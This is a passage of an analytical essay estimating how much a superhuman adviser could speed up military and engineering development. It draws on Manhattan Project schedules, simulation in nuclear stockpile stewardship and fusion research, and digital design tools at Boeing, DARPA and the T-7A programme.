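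The dates in Gosling's history allow an estimate of the time saved after that point. For the plutonium bomb, the dates start on the day Groves told the chemical company DuPont to begin designing and building the production plant.

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Order to groundbreaking at the first Hanford reactor | 1 December 1942 to 27 August 1943 | 9 |
| Building the reactor | 27 August 1943 to 27 September 1944 | 13 |
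| Start-up to first plutonium at Los Alamos | 27 September 1944 to 2 February 1945 | 4 |
| First plutonium to the first test | 2 February to 16 July 1945 | 5.5 |

In the first of these stages, engineers took until late February 1943 to choose how to cool the reactor. A finished design in December might have saved up to three months, but the Army also had to buy the land. It paid landowners more in out-of-court settlements to get it sooner. Building the reactor then took over a year. DuPont struggled to recruit and keep workers, who lived in tents and barracks.

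Within hours of starting, the reactor began to lose power because a by-product was stifling the reaction. Engineers overcame the problem without rebuilding the reactor by using spare capacity that DuPont had installed and some scientists had criticized as excessive. The first irradiated fuel came out on Christmas Day. Advice would have saved at most the three months between start-up and then, and probably much less, since the fuel had to spend time in the reactor anyway.

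The Manhattan Project's best-known dead end was the plutonium gun. From spring 1943 Los Alamos concentrated on gun designs for both uranium and plutonium, and gave low priority to implosion, which was harder. Measurements of reactor-made plutonium then showed that it would not work in a gun. The laboratory dropped the plutonium gun on 17 July 1944 and tested an implosion device 364 days later.

The dead end probably delayed the test by about two months at most, although it looks like a loss of a year or more. Plutonium began arriving in quantity only in May 1945, so if the laboratory had finished the implosion design in 1944, it would have had to wait for the plutonium.

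Ord suggests that knowing about the problem earlier might even have done harm. Implosion was so difficult that planners who had foreseen the need for it might have given up on plutonium. An adviser that warned of the obstacle without supplying the solution could have led the project to abandon an approach that worked.

By a rough and fairly generous estimate, an oracle would have saved eight of the 31.5 months: three on the reactor design, three on the start-up problem and two on implosion. That implies a speed-up of about a third. The savings also depend on one another. If an oracle had helped only with the reactor, the plutonium would have arrived up to six months earlier, but Los Alamos would not have been ready to use it. Most of the remaining 23.5 months went on acquiring land, building plants and running them.

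The case for advice is stronger for the uranium route, because faults in new equipment directly limited production. Groves wanted the first electromagnetic unit running by 1 July 1943. Leaks, failed welds and short circuits held the plant back, and the first four units did not operate together until April 1944, four months late. Drawings were also late at times because the plant's draughtsmen could not keep up with the builders. At the gaseous diffusion plant, engineers still could not make an essential component of adequate quality in early 1944, a year after the President approved the plant. The plant did not overcome most of its problems until March 1945.

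Asking an adviser for the single best enrichment method might also have been unhelpful, because the methods worked better in combination. Officials had considered thermal diffusion but passed it over as too slow to make a major contribution. In April 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested using it to supply partly enriched uranium to the electromagnetic plant. Oak Ridge eventually ran thermal diffusion, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation together. Ord reports that linking the processes greatly improved efficiency, since each worked best at a different level of enrichment. An adviser who recommended this combination in 1942 could have brought the uranium bomb forward, perhaps by many months. Workers would still have had to build the gaseous diffusion plant, which had about two million square feet of floor space and its own power station.

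In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, the President's science adviser, told Roosevelt that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945. Despite the faults and dead ends, the first test came only about two weeks after that period ended. Bush's estimate may have been lucky, but the result is what we would expect from Nelson's argument, because the project funded several routes and no single failure delayed it for long.

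### When one failure guides the next attempt

Chemists could start all four attempts at the fibre on the same day, but engineers often need the results of one test before they know what to build next. Scherer found that the case for running projects one after another is stronger when finishing one makes later ones more likely to succeed. In such work, perfect advice can save time that even a well-funded programme could not save by spending more.

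Suppose a radar needs ten rework cycles of two months each, or 20 months in total. Doubling the budget to add a second team would do little to shorten this, because that team would start with no more knowledge than the first and need much the same cycles. With a flawless design, the engineers would need only one cycle to confirm that the radar worked, and would finish 18 months sooner.

Rounds of this kind were normal in the projects Klein describes in *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (1962), which draws mainly on about fifty RAND case studies of military research and development. Four of six fighters ended up with different engines from the ones planned, and five needed extensive changes to their airframes.

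He also examined a dozen airborne radar programmes. In all but two, developers spent several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it. Most of these radars relied on principles that engineers had understood since the Second World War, and much of the trouble came from poor reliability rather than missing science. Engineers ran the equipment until it broke, corrected the main causes and ran it again, then moved on to harsher conditions. Experts often could not agree on what had caused a serious failure. The standing adviser described earlier would help a great deal with diagnosing such failures, even if its original design for the radar had been imperfect.

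Klein uses the jet engine compressor to show why calculation could not replace these tests. In theory, engineers could use the equations of airflow to predict how a compressor would perform, but in practice the equations gave only a rough idea of which designs would be good. Engineers found a good one through experience, luck and many experiments.

Rocket engineers faced a similar problem in the early 1960s with the F-1, the first-stage engine of the Saturn V Moon rocket. It suffered from combustion instability, in which pressure waves in the burning propellant can grow until they destroy the engine. Theory could not reliably predict which design of injector, the part that sprays propellant into the chamber, would prevent this. Engineers tested injectors in full-size engines, setting off small explosive charges in the chamber to see whether the resulting pressure waves died away. Then they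 changed the design and tried again.

NASA could not safely launch astronauts on the Saturn V until its F-1 engine was stable, so the trial and error on the injector was on the engine's critical path. More test stands would have let the engineers try several injectors at once, but they would still have needed test results to know which changes were worth making. A flawless injector design at the start would have removed most of that work.

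Klein also found that problems in getting new equipment into production were usually much easier to overcome than problems in developing it, which strengthens the case for the oracle. This seems to conflict with the Manhattan Project, where production plants took most of the money and time, probably because Klein's cases were mainly aircraft, radars and missiles. Much of the industry for those already existed, whereas the Manhattan Project had to create an industry to make its materials. Perfect technical choices should therefore save a larger share of the schedule for a new radar than for a weapon whose main ingredient nobody yet produces.

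### A route that nobody had considered

These estimates mostly assume that the oracle chooses among approaches people already know, but it might propose a new one. If it knew a fifth way to make the fibre, and that way took six months, its owner would finish a year ahead of an army that funded the other four at once. More money would not close that gap unless the army's own chemists thought of the fifth way. For the same reason, a better-informed project might need less time and money than the Manhattan Project spent on its plants.

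The abandoned centrifuge supports this argument. According to Ord, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union made centrifuges work after the war, and the machines became about 50 times more efficient than the other enrichment methods. The improvements were fairly minor and used existing engineering techniques. Ord thinks the wartime teams failed because they settled on a basic design too soon and then only adjusted it. An oracle in 1942 could plausibly have told them what to change without using any new physics.

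A more efficient process might have needed a much smaller plant, but it is harder to say how much sooner that plant would have been ready. In 1942 engineers estimated that a useful plant might need tens of thousands of centrifuges. A better design would presumably have reduced that number, but factories would still have had to make precise, fast-spinning machines in quantity, which they had never done. Neither Gosling nor Ord estimates how long that would have taken in wartime.

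A cheaper route can also take just as long. The plutonium bomb cost about a third as much as the uranium bomb, yet Ord reports that the project finished the first of each within three days of the other. The comparison is imperfect, because managers had the same wartime deadline for both and spent whatever they needed to meet it. To beat that date, an oracle's owner would have needed a plant that was faster to build as well as cheaper.

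## When simulation can replace physical tests

Even a flawless design would still have to go through its planned tests. An oracle that could predict exactly how a machine would behave might make many of those tests unnecessary. Engineers already replace some physical tests of aircraft, chips and nuclear weapons with computer simulations. They trust simulations most when they have measurements from similar systems.

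### Verification and validation

Suppose engineers write a program to calculate whether a fragment will break through the combat helmet. Verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, for example by running it on a simple case with a known answer. Validation means checking its predictions against measurements, in this case by shooting at helmets. A program can pass verification and fail validation if its equations leave out something important, such as the way resin weakens with age. An oracle could do all the verification itself, because that is mathematics, but validation needs measurements, though those from earlier tests are sometimes enough.

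A validated program is most reliable within the range of the measurements used to validate it. Suppose a laboratory finds that fragments break through the shell at 700 metres per second when the shell is at 0°C, 690 at 20°C and 680 at 40°C. A straight line gives 685 at 30°C, which is probably about right. The same line gives 655 at 90°C, but if the resin softens sharply at 70°C, the true figure might be 400. The three measurements are equally consistent with both figures, but someone who knew about resins would suspect softening and could check by heating a small sample in an oven.

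Raymond O'Toole, then acting director of the Pentagon testing office DOT&E, told the US Senate that simulation could supplement live tests of weapons and sometimes replace them, provided that independent experts check each simulation against relevant data (*Statement by Raymond D. O'Toole, Jr*, 2021). The Tomahawk cruise missile programme did this by repeatedly comparing its simulation with live flights, and could then evaluate the missile with fewer flights. O'Toole also said that the US Navy needed a simulation to evaluate a ship's defences against some anti-ship missiles, because it could not safely fire them at a crewed ship. It also needed live data from an uncrewed vessel to validate that simulation, and at the time it had no clear plan to obtain either.

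Sandia National Laboratories took a similar approach to a new truck for carrying nuclear weapons. In *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes*, Gayoung Lee (2026) reports that engineers used rockets to drive a prototype into a barrier, in the second and last full-scale crash test. They will use the data to build a simulation that covers many other kinds of crash. Two crash tests may therefore replace dozens, but the engineers still thought they needed some physical testing.

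### Maintaining nuclear weapons without exploding them

The largest attempt to replace tests with simulation concerns the American nuclear stockpile. The United States has carried out 1,030 nuclear tests, the last on 23 September 1992, according to *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. In 1993 Congress and the President told the Department of Energy to find other ways to preserve its knowledge of nuclear weapons. This led to the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which the National Academies, a body that advises the US government on science, described in an evaluation Congress requested in 2006.

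The programme relies heavily on its archive of past tests. Over many decades, weapons scientists have developed simulations that combine physical theory with measurements of materials and data from old explosions. The scientists adjust the simulations until the results match selected tests. Because the simulations are partly fitted to the weapons whose behaviour they predict, they are more trustworthy for those weapons than for an unfamiliar design.

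Faster computers allow more detailed simulations. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the warhead programme, has a supercomputer called El Capitan with a peak speed of 1.8 quintillion calculations a second. The agency's head told Congress about it in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (Williams, 2026).

Scientists also collect new data without nuclear explosions. In subcritical experiments, they subject nuclear material to extreme conditions without allowing a self-sustaining chain reaction. In another experiment, scientists exposed plutonium samples to a pulse of neutrons at the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser in California. According to ExecutiveGov, some of the samples came from a warhead component made in the late 1980s and others from a newly made one. Technicians also regularly dismantle weapons from the stockpile to look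 for signs of ageing. Williams told senators in May 2026 that his agency conducts more than a thousand non-explosive tests on the stockpile every year.

Each year, the directors of the three weapons laboratories each use all this evidence to assess whether the stockpile is safe, reliable and effective, and whether the country needs to resume nuclear testing. They report their conclusions in letters to the Secretary of Energy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025), one of the three, says that old test data, simulations and modern experiments together inform its experts' judgement.

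This substitute for test explosions is expensive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), the NNSA requested $4.57 billion for its research and engineering programme in fiscal 2027, up from $3.31 billion in the previous year's regular budget. GAO says the work also depends on a skilled workforce and specialised facilities, many of them decades old. An oracle could replace some of the workers' skill, but its owner would still need the facilities.

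### Comparing margin with uncertainty

Since 2001 the three weapons laboratories have used a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties to decide whether a prediction is good enough to rely on. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, assessed the method and noted that the halt to testing rules out direct experimental checks (Eardley et al., 2005). For each step that must go right, scientists estimate how far the expected performance is from the point of failure. They divide this margin by the total uncertainty in their estimates. A ratio well above 1 gives them confidence, while a ratio below 1 means the step could fail even if every estimate is within its stated error.

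Suppose the helmet must stop fragments travelling at 600 metres per second, and tests show that its shell fails at about 700. The margin is 100. If the speed of the fragments varies by up to 20 and the failure speed is uncertain by 30, the total uncertainty is 50 and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2. Suppose engineers then propose a lighter fibre that nobody has tested. They calculate the same failure speed, but it is uncertain by 130, so the total uncertainty rises to 150 and the ratio falls to about 0.67.

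| Helmet | Expected failure speed (m/s) | Margin | Uncertainty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old fibre, tested | 700 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| New fibre, untested | 700 | 100 | 150 | 0.7 |
| New fibre, tested | 700 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| New fibre, untested but thicker | 900 | 300 | 150 | 2 |

The engineers can restore the ratio by testing the new shell, which reduces the uncertainty, or by making it thicker, which increases the margin. If each extra millimetre raises the failure speed by 50 metres per second, a 10-millimetre shell would have to be 14 millimetres thick and 40% heavier. Making the shell thicker would save the army the testing time, but it would lose much of the advantage of the lighter fibre.

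The National Academies judged the method sound but found weaknesses in how the laboratories applied it. Scientists can add uncertainties together in a simple case like the helmet, but that may not be valid for a complicated machine in which one weak step affects the next. The laboratories also had not finished identifying the steps that needed a margin. A high ratio does not protect against a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. An oracle could help a great deal by pointing out possible failures that human experts had missed.

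### New warheads based on tested designs

Most of the stewardship programme's work has been to keep tested designs working. Even this gets harder with time, because each refurbishment can introduce small changes that take a warhead further from the tested version. In the 2000s the NNSA proposed a replacement warhead that would be easier to maintain without tests, but Congress refused to fund it in the 2008 budget. The National Academies concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a nuclear test if it was close enough to designs they had already tested. They asked the laboratories to work out how to measure that closeness.

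Officials have since adopted a similar condition. The Department of Energy (2024) has a category for new warheads that no existing warhead can replace, but they must use previously tested designs and components and need no further nuclear tests. The only warhead in this category is the W93, for submarine-launched missiles. According to a Department of Energy (2023) fact sheet, all the W93's key nuclear components will come from deployed or previously tested designs. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which is designing the nuclear part, is updating those components with modern materials and manufacturing methods.

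Juliana Hsu, Livermore's programme manager for the W87-1, a warhead for land-based missiles, said in a 2022 statement that every part would be newly made from well-established design knowledge (quoted in The Cipher Brief, *As America's Nuclear Arsenal Upgrades, Usual Testing is Scrapped*). Earlier refurbishments had reused parts that the country could no longer manufacture. The laboratories must therefore show that new factories can reproduce what the old ones made, which explains the comparison of old and new plutonium.

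Confidence in these warheads depends on using familiar nuclear parts. According to Physics Today's *Take your pick a new warhead or a new program of record*, many experts have said that a warhead with new nuclear components would need an underground test. Even when no test is needed, designers with less data usually have to allow more weight or size for the same confidence. Robert Webster, a senior weapons official at Los Alamos, told ExchangeMonitor (2024) that Scorpius, a planned machine for subcritical experiments, would help designers judge how light and streamlined they could make a warhead while remaining almost certain that it would explode only when it was supposed to. He wasn't sure the W93 would need that data.

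These programmes have also been slow, even without nuclear tests. Williams expects the first production W87-1 in the early 2030s and W93 production from the mid-2030s. He told Congress that the country's production plants lacked the capability and capacity to meet demand on time, and called restoring them his highest priority. His agency has set up a team that aims to demonstrate novel systems within two years and deliver something usable two years later. That would be much faster, but the team only began work in 2025 and has yet to show it can meet this target.

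### The dispute over new nuclear tests

In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons. It was also unclear whether the President meant nuclear explosions or flights of missiles without warheads.

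Officials responsible for the weapons still say they have no technical need for test explosions. Military Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026) reports that Admiral Richard Correll endorsed the latest annual finding at his confirmation hearing in March. ExchangeMonitor's *Wright* (2026) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright agreed in May, though he said the President might have other reasons to test. Thomas DiNanno, a State Department official, argued for testing in March. In a Reuters report carried as Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026), he accused Russia and China of secret underground explosions and said that American restraint put the country at an "intolerable disadvantage". Both countries deny the accusation.

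As of 9 October 2026, the United States had threatened to resume nuclear testing but had not done so. On that date Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns against testing, said in *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations. According to the NNSA (2026), an underground explosion in Nevada on 30 September used chemical explosives and was meant to improve detection of other countries' nuclear tests.

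The dispute is mostly about what rivals are doing, and none of these officials claims that the simulations have failed. But the laboratories are judging their own work, and they have not been able to check their predictions against a nuclear explosion since 1992. The laboratories' confidence shows that experts will rely on simulation for weapons close to tested ones, but it does not establish how often the simulations are wrong.

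The archive may also give the United States an advantage over its rivals. The United States carried out about half of the 2,056 tests that TASS counts worldwide. Experts told Losey (2025) that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and could catch up on nuclear knowledge. An oracle's owner with few past tests would have much less data for validating a simulation, however capable the oracle was.

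### A forecast that was ten years early

The National Ignition Facility shows what can happen when scientists rely on simulations beyond the range of earlier measurements. It fires 192 laser beams at a target, a small metal container holding a capsule of hydrogen fuel a few millimetres across. The beams heat the inside of the container, which gives off X-rays that crush the capsule until the fuel begins to fuse. Scientists usually define ignition at the facility as producing more fusion energy than the lasers deliver to the target.

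Simulations led planners at the National Ignition Facility to expect fusion ignition by the end of an experimental campaign that finished in September 2012. Researchers had checked the programs against experiments on earlier lasers, but the new facility delivered tens of times more energy. The campaign's best shots produced only a few thousandths of a megajoule of fusion energy from well over a megajoule of laser light.

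Outside reviewers who examined the results in 2012 and 2013 found that the capsules did not behave as the simulations predicted. Fusion output was roughly three to ten times lower than predicted, and the pressure at the centre of the fuel was two to three times too low. In December 2012 the NNSA told Congress that it was too early to say whether the facility could achieve ignition. A review the agency published in 2016 still treated this as an open question.

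Researchers found several causes through further experiments. The capsules were imploding unevenly, and small disturbances grew and mixed capsule material into the fuel, which cooled it. One source of disturbance was the extremely thin membrane that held the capsule in place. The researchers changed the timing of the laser pulse to make the implosion more stable, replaced the plastic capsule with a diamond one, and narrowed the tube that fills it. They finally achieved ignition on 5 December 2022.

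| Shot | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 1.9 | 1.35 | 0.7 |
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.9 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

The last figures in the table come from Williams, who called them new records for fusion energy and the ratio of output to input.

Missing data accounts for only part of the ten years. Better physicists might have anticipated some of the problems, and an oracle might have suggested the diamond capsule in 2010. But the researchers needed measurements from the facility to find out which disturbances mattered most, and their predictions improved as those measurements accumulated. Before the December 2022 shot, a Livermore team combined simulations with results from earlier shots and calculated that the probability of ignition was about 70%. By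 then the team was predicting the effect of a modest change to a design that had already come close to ignition.

The facility's experience also shows the limits of predicting performance from a design alone. After the August 2021 shot, researchers tried several times to repeat it, and their best attempt produced only about half as much energy. They attributed much of the shortfall to tiny flaws that differed from one capsule to the next. For the successful shot in 2022, they added margin by using slightly more laser energy and a thicker capsule, which was less sensitive to such flaws.

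### The untested bomb of 1945

The uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 is the best-known case of a new weapon being used without a nuclear test of the complete design. The Manhattan Project had tested the plutonium bomb's implosion method in July, but the uranium bomb used the simpler gun method, and its designers trusted its large margins. They had measured the relevant properties of uranium in the laboratory and test-fired the gun with substitute material.

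Skipping the test also saved time. Enriched uranium was so scarce that a test would have used up the material for the only uranium bomb available that summer, and replacing it would have taken months. An adviser can therefore shorten a weapon's development by recommending a conservative design that people can trust after testing only its parts. A separate condition is that leaders trust the adviser's word in the same way.

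The uranium bomb's conservative design was inefficient. The bomb released less energy than the plutonium bomb, about 15 kilotons against 21, although it contained several times as much nuclear material. The United States soon abandoned the design for most purposes. Extra margin can require much more work to produce material, as the project's enrichment costs show. A conservative design gets a weapon into use sooner only if skipping the test saves more time than producing the extra material takes.

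Conservative design is more practical for some weapons than for others. An army may accept a bunker twice as thick as necessary. A fighter whose structure weighed twice as much as necessary would probably lose to its rivals, and a similarly overweight missile might not reach its target.

### Whether a superhuman mind needs fewer measurements

A superhuman mind might need far less data than human engineers do, because it could extract more from old experiments, notice patterns across distant fields, and calculate some material properties from basic physics. The history of the National Ignition Facility doesn't rule this out, because it shows only what human scientists and their programs failed to predict.

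The objection is partly right, and a simple calculation shows how much time fewer tests might save. Suppose a helmet shell cracks from one of 16 equally likely causes. If engineers test for one cause at a time, they need more than eight tests on average to identify it. If an oracle designs each test so that the result eliminates half of the remaining causes, they need four. At two months a test, the search takes 8 months instead of about 17. If the oracle can also rule out 12 of the causes before testing starts, the engineers need two tests, which take 4 months.

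| How engineers find the cause | Average number of tests | Time at two months each |
|---|---|---|
| One cause at a time | 8.4 | 17 months |
| Each test halves the list | 4 | 8 months |
| Oracle eliminates 12 causes first, then halves the list | 2 | 4 months |

If each test has only two possible results, finding the right one of 16 equally likely causes takes at least four tests on average, because each result can at best halve the list. Tests with better instruments can narrow the list faster. High-speed cameras and sensors in the shell might identify the cause in a single shot, and an oracle could tell engineers where to put them. Better-chosen experiments could therefore plausibly save a lot of time, especially in work that normally needs many rework cycles.

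An oracle could eliminate testing only if existing information were enough to determine the result. For some properties, it is. Physicists can calculate how a simple crystal will respond to pressure, and an oracle could presumably do the same for more complicated materials. But the strength of a real shell also depends on impurities in the resin, the temperature of the press and how long the fibre spent in storage. If nobody has recorded these, an oracle can't calculate them from basic physics. The same is true of plutonium, whose behaviour depends partly on its age and how a particular factory made it.

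Flaws in individual units pose a similar problem. An oracle might calculate that a hidden bubble of a certain size would make a helmet fail, but it could not know which helmets had such a bubble unless somebody inspected them. It could recommend a quick scan in place of a destructive test, or a thicker shell that would tolerate the bubble. The contaminated battery that spoiled a THAAD test was such a flaw.

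A flawless design cut the hypothetical 12-year programme to 6 years, including 2.5 years of planned building and testing. If tests take up 1.5 of those 2.5 years and validated simulation replaces two-thirds of that testing, the programme takes 5 years and the overall speed-up rises from 2 to 2.4. The saving would be larger for a design close to ones engineers had already measured. It would be smaller for a machine that depended on unfamiliar materials or conditions, because people would first have to collect data for the simulation.

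## What better design tools have done to schedules so far

Since about 1980, engineers have adopted several tools that greatly improved their designs. Each adoption partly tested the claim that better design brings earlier delivery. The tools made particular steps much faster or more accurate, but delivery dates usually improved far less, and in one or two cases they got worse.

### Fewer wings in the wind tunnel

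Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) uses computers to calculate how air flows around a shape. Before CFD was reliable, Boeing built scale models of many possible wings and compared them in wind tunnels. *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (Ball, 2008), a set of slides by a Boeing chief engineer, shows that the number of wings tested fell from 77 for the 767, an airliner of the early 1980s, to 11 for the 787. Boeing's press releases give lower counts for the older aircraft, perhaps because of a different counting method. Boeing (2003) put the 767's total at more than 50, and Boeing (2004) mentioned as many as 60 in the past. In both releases, Boeing expected to test a dozen or fewer for the 787.

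Boeing (2009) claimed a 50% reduction in wind-tunnel testing for shaping the aircraft's outer surface, less than the 86% drop in the number of wings. Engineers presumably tested each remaining wing more thoroughly. Ball still described certification by simulation as a hope for the future, because aircraft makers had to demonstrate safety on real hardware.

Despite better design tools, the 787 took longer to go from launch to first delivery than the 767. Boeing launched the 767 in July 1978 and delivered the first one 49 months later. It launched the 787 in April 2004 and delivered the first one 89 months later, more than three years behind schedule. The delay came mainly from problems other than aerodynamics, including unfinished sections from suppliers, a shortage of fasteners, and a join between the wing and the body that engineers had to strengthen. The comparison is also unfair to the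 787, which was a much more ambitious aircraft, with composites making up half of its structure. In any case, Boeing had presented the reduction in wind-tunnel tests mainly as a way to control costs.

For the 777, which came between the two, Boeing concentrated on a different source of rework: parts that clashed or did not fit. Factory workers had often found such problems on earlier aircraft, and engineers then had to change the drawings. *The Boeing 777* (Glende, 1997) describes how the company modelled the parts in three dimensions and assembled the aircraft on a computer first, which made a full-size mock-up unnecessary. Designers worked in 238 teams with manufacturing staff, and often with suppliers and airlines too. Boeing aimed to halve changes, errors and rework. Glende, the chief engineer for the aircraft's systems, reported 60% to 90% fewer changes and fitting problems than on the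 767.

The 777 came about as close to a flawless design as any of these cases in how well its parts fit together. Yet it took about four and a half years from approval in 1990 to first delivery in May 1995, slightly longer than the 767. Boeing gained mainly in cost, with a projected saving of 15% to 20% for the whole programme. It had also promised airlines a delivery date before it knew how well the new methods would work, so fewer mistakes were more likely to keep the aircraft on schedule than to bring it out early.

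The 777 did save time in one way that its delivery date doesn't show. Regulators had previously wanted two years of airline service before they let a new twin-engine aircraft fly routes that took it up to three hours from an airport. The 777 had that approval when it entered service, so airlines could use it on such routes up to two years sooner. Boeing achieved this by testing more, running the engines through 3,000 cycles on the ground and flying an aircraft through 1,000 cycles of simulated airline service.

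### Chips and the advantage of an existing factory

Chip designers rely on simulation more than almost any other engineers. A chip factory gives them tested models of its transistors and rules about what it can make, so they can check a design in detail before ordering any chips. This matters because fixing a mistake later means making new masks (the stencils that carry the circuit pattern) and waiting months for another batch.

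Most custom chips still need correction after the first version. In the Wilson Research Group's 2024 survey of engineers, only 14% of custom chip projects produced a first version good enough for production, down from 24% two years earlier. Three-quarters of projects ran late. A likely explanation for the drop is that companies used better tools to attempt more complicated chips; simulation software did not get worse in those two years.

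A hypothetical chip takes 28 months to develop: 18 for engineers to design and check it, 4 for the factory to make and test the first batch, and 6 to correct and remake it. A tool that halved the original design time but left the same mistakes would reduce the total to 19 months. An oracle that instantly gave a flawless design would reduce it to 4 months, a sevenfold speed-up.

The same oracle only halved the schedule of the hypothetical 12-year weapon programme. Chip development sped up more, mostly because the factory already exists and can make any chip that follows its rules. Where an industry has such a factory, design and rework take up most of the critical path, so design advice saves a lot of time.

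### DARPA's attempt to develop vehicles like chips

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to create similar conditions for military vehicles. Its Adaptive Vehicle Make programme aimed to make development at least five times faster. *The META Toolchain* (Sztipanovits, Bapty and colleagues, 2015), by the developers of the programme's design software, attributes long schedules mainly to the difficulty of predicting how a machine will perform once it is built. Engineers therefore have to rework their designs repeatedly.

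DARPA wanted designers to combine parts from a library of computer models. Software would check how each combination behaved mechanically, electrically and thermally, and whether a factory could make it. Designs were meant to be "correct by construction", meaning that the design method itself would prevent faults. A flexible factory would then switch quickly from one vehicle to another, as chip factories switch between chips.

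The most detailed support for the fivefold goal came from *Feasibility of a 5x Speedup in System Development due to META Design*, in which the MIT engineer Olivier de Weck simulated the development process. In the simulation, a project with 3,000 requirements took 70 months by traditional methods and about 16 by DARPA's, a speed-up of 4.4. When de Weck checked the model against data from the 777's electrical power system, the speed-up was 3.8.

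These results depended on assumptions about the tools, including that they would catch 70% of problems early. Under the speed-up formula, a 4.4-fold speed-up requires design and rework to take up at least 77% of the schedule. Delay records from real weapon programmes are compatible with design and rework taking up half the schedule or less, but those programmes include production and approvals, which were probably only a small part of de Weck's simulated project.

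DARPA then tried the tools on hardware. In 2013 more than 1,000 people in over 200 teams competed to design the drivetrain of an amphibious vehicle, and a team of three won the $1 million prize (DARPA 2013). DARPA had the power pack from the winning design built and tested. It said early results showed that the tools could produce viable designs and get them built correctly and quickly (DARPA 2014), but it did not report how long a conventional company would have taken.

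DARPA then cancelled the two remaining open competitions and prepared to hand the tools to a new manufacturing institute, years earlier than planned. It presented this as a success and explained that military design needs specific qualifications and involves sensitive information that does not belong in a public contest. A smaller hull design exercise followed in 2014, but the programme never produced a complete vehicle.

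So nobody knows whether the fivefold goal was realistic. Sztipanovits and colleagues wrote that "significantly more data is needed" to measure the tools' effect. They also thought the library of component models was too limited to have much influence outside the programme, although DARPA had expected the library to contribute most to the speed-up.

An oracle could do much of what the programme found hard. Large aerospace and car companies use around 5,000 separate design tools, and connecting them is expensive and error-prone. An oracle could write the connecting software or make many of the tools unnecessary. It could also write the component models, but somebody would still have to run each engine and gearbox on a test stand to validate its model, unless good measurements already existed. The oracle's owner would also have to build the flexible factory.

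### The digitally designed T-7A

The T-7A Red Hawk is a jet trainer that Boeing developed with the Swedish company Saab. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force greenlights T-7A Red Hawk for production following Milestone C* (2026) describes it as the service's first aircraft designed and built entirely by digital methods, which the service hoped would streamline development and production. Boeing wanted to use the same approach for other aircraft. It planned to build the first few of each type in simulation and solve the design and production problems there, according to Defense Daily's *Boeing Wants to Scale Up T-7A Red Hawk Approach for Other Planes*.

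The early work was quick. The Air Force began the competition for a new trainer in 2013, Boeing's aircraft flew in 2016, and Boeing won a $9.2 billion fixed-price contract in 2018. Progress after that was much slower, and Militär Aktuell's *Boeing Saab T-7A jet trainer continues to drag on* puts the programme six to seven years behind its original schedule.

The Air Force approved production of the first 14 T-7A trainers in April 2026 and expects the T-7A to start replacing its T-38s in 2027. GAO reports that most developmental testing will finish by April 2028 and the lower-priority tests by May 2029, so some of it will come after the operational tests of the aircraft's initial capabilities. GAO warned that so much overlap between testing and production often leads to delays and higher costs. The programme office replied that it had to weigh this risk against the risk of flying the 60-year-old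 T-38 for longer.

GAO says the latest delays happened because engineers needed to do more analysis, the software took longer than expected, and test pilots had fewer aircraft to fly than planned. Fewer aircraft were available because the programme was short of spare parts and had problems with maintenance staff. Boeing estimates that it needs four more interim software releases and then another before the aircraft has a usable initial capability.

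Breaking Defense (2026) investigated the T-7A and found further problems. Two of its sources thought the aircraft showed promise but worried about the speed of its development, and argued that the government had not held Boeing to its contract. The Naval Postgraduate School (2026), summarizing the investigation, mentioned continuing design flaws and said that Boeing did not obtain critical technical data from its suppliers, so the Air Force lacked information it needed to set safe operating limits. The aviation magazine FLYING, also reporting on the investigation, wrote that the aircraft still could not fly in rain.

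A flawless design would have prevented the T-7A's design flaws and probably most of its software trouble, but it would not have supplied spare parts or mechanics. The missing supplier data would have hampered a superhuman adviser too, because it would have needed the same data to calculate the aircraft's limits. GAO does not say how much of the delay each cause accounts for, so we can't tell from the T-7A how many years better design could have saved. The program does show that an aircraft designed with digital methods can make its first flight quickly and still be delivered late.

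### Whether programmes used the tools properly

Supporters of digital engineering can reply that the T-7A was not a fair test, because the programme has a digital model of the aircraft but no plans for a digital twin or a digital thread. A digital twin is a virtual copy that updates automatically with measurements from the real machine, and a digital thread gives everyone on a programme access to current data throughout a product's life. GAO recommends both, and found that leading companies use them to catch design flaws and make production more efficient.

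GAO's 2026 survey suggests that few other programmes have used these tools fully enough to test them either. Only four of the 48 programmes surveyed were developing or planning a digital twin that met GAO's standard, and another four planned a version without real-time data. Seven were developing or planning a full digital thread, and four had begun testing, or planned to test, a complete digital prototype in a simulated operating environment.

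This only partly supports the reply. The low numbers explain why the tools have had little effect on the Pentagon's average schedule, but they are not evidence that digital twins would have shortened it. All four programmes with plans that met the standard were still working out how to implement them, so GAO had no finished weapon to compare with the rest.

One of those four is the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which is meant to fly faster and farther than the Black Hawk helicopter. The Army designated it a "pathfinder" for digital engineering, but in a March 2024 review the programme found a high risk of missing its schedule. An analysis showed that production could start up to 18 months late. The aircraft was also getting too heavy.

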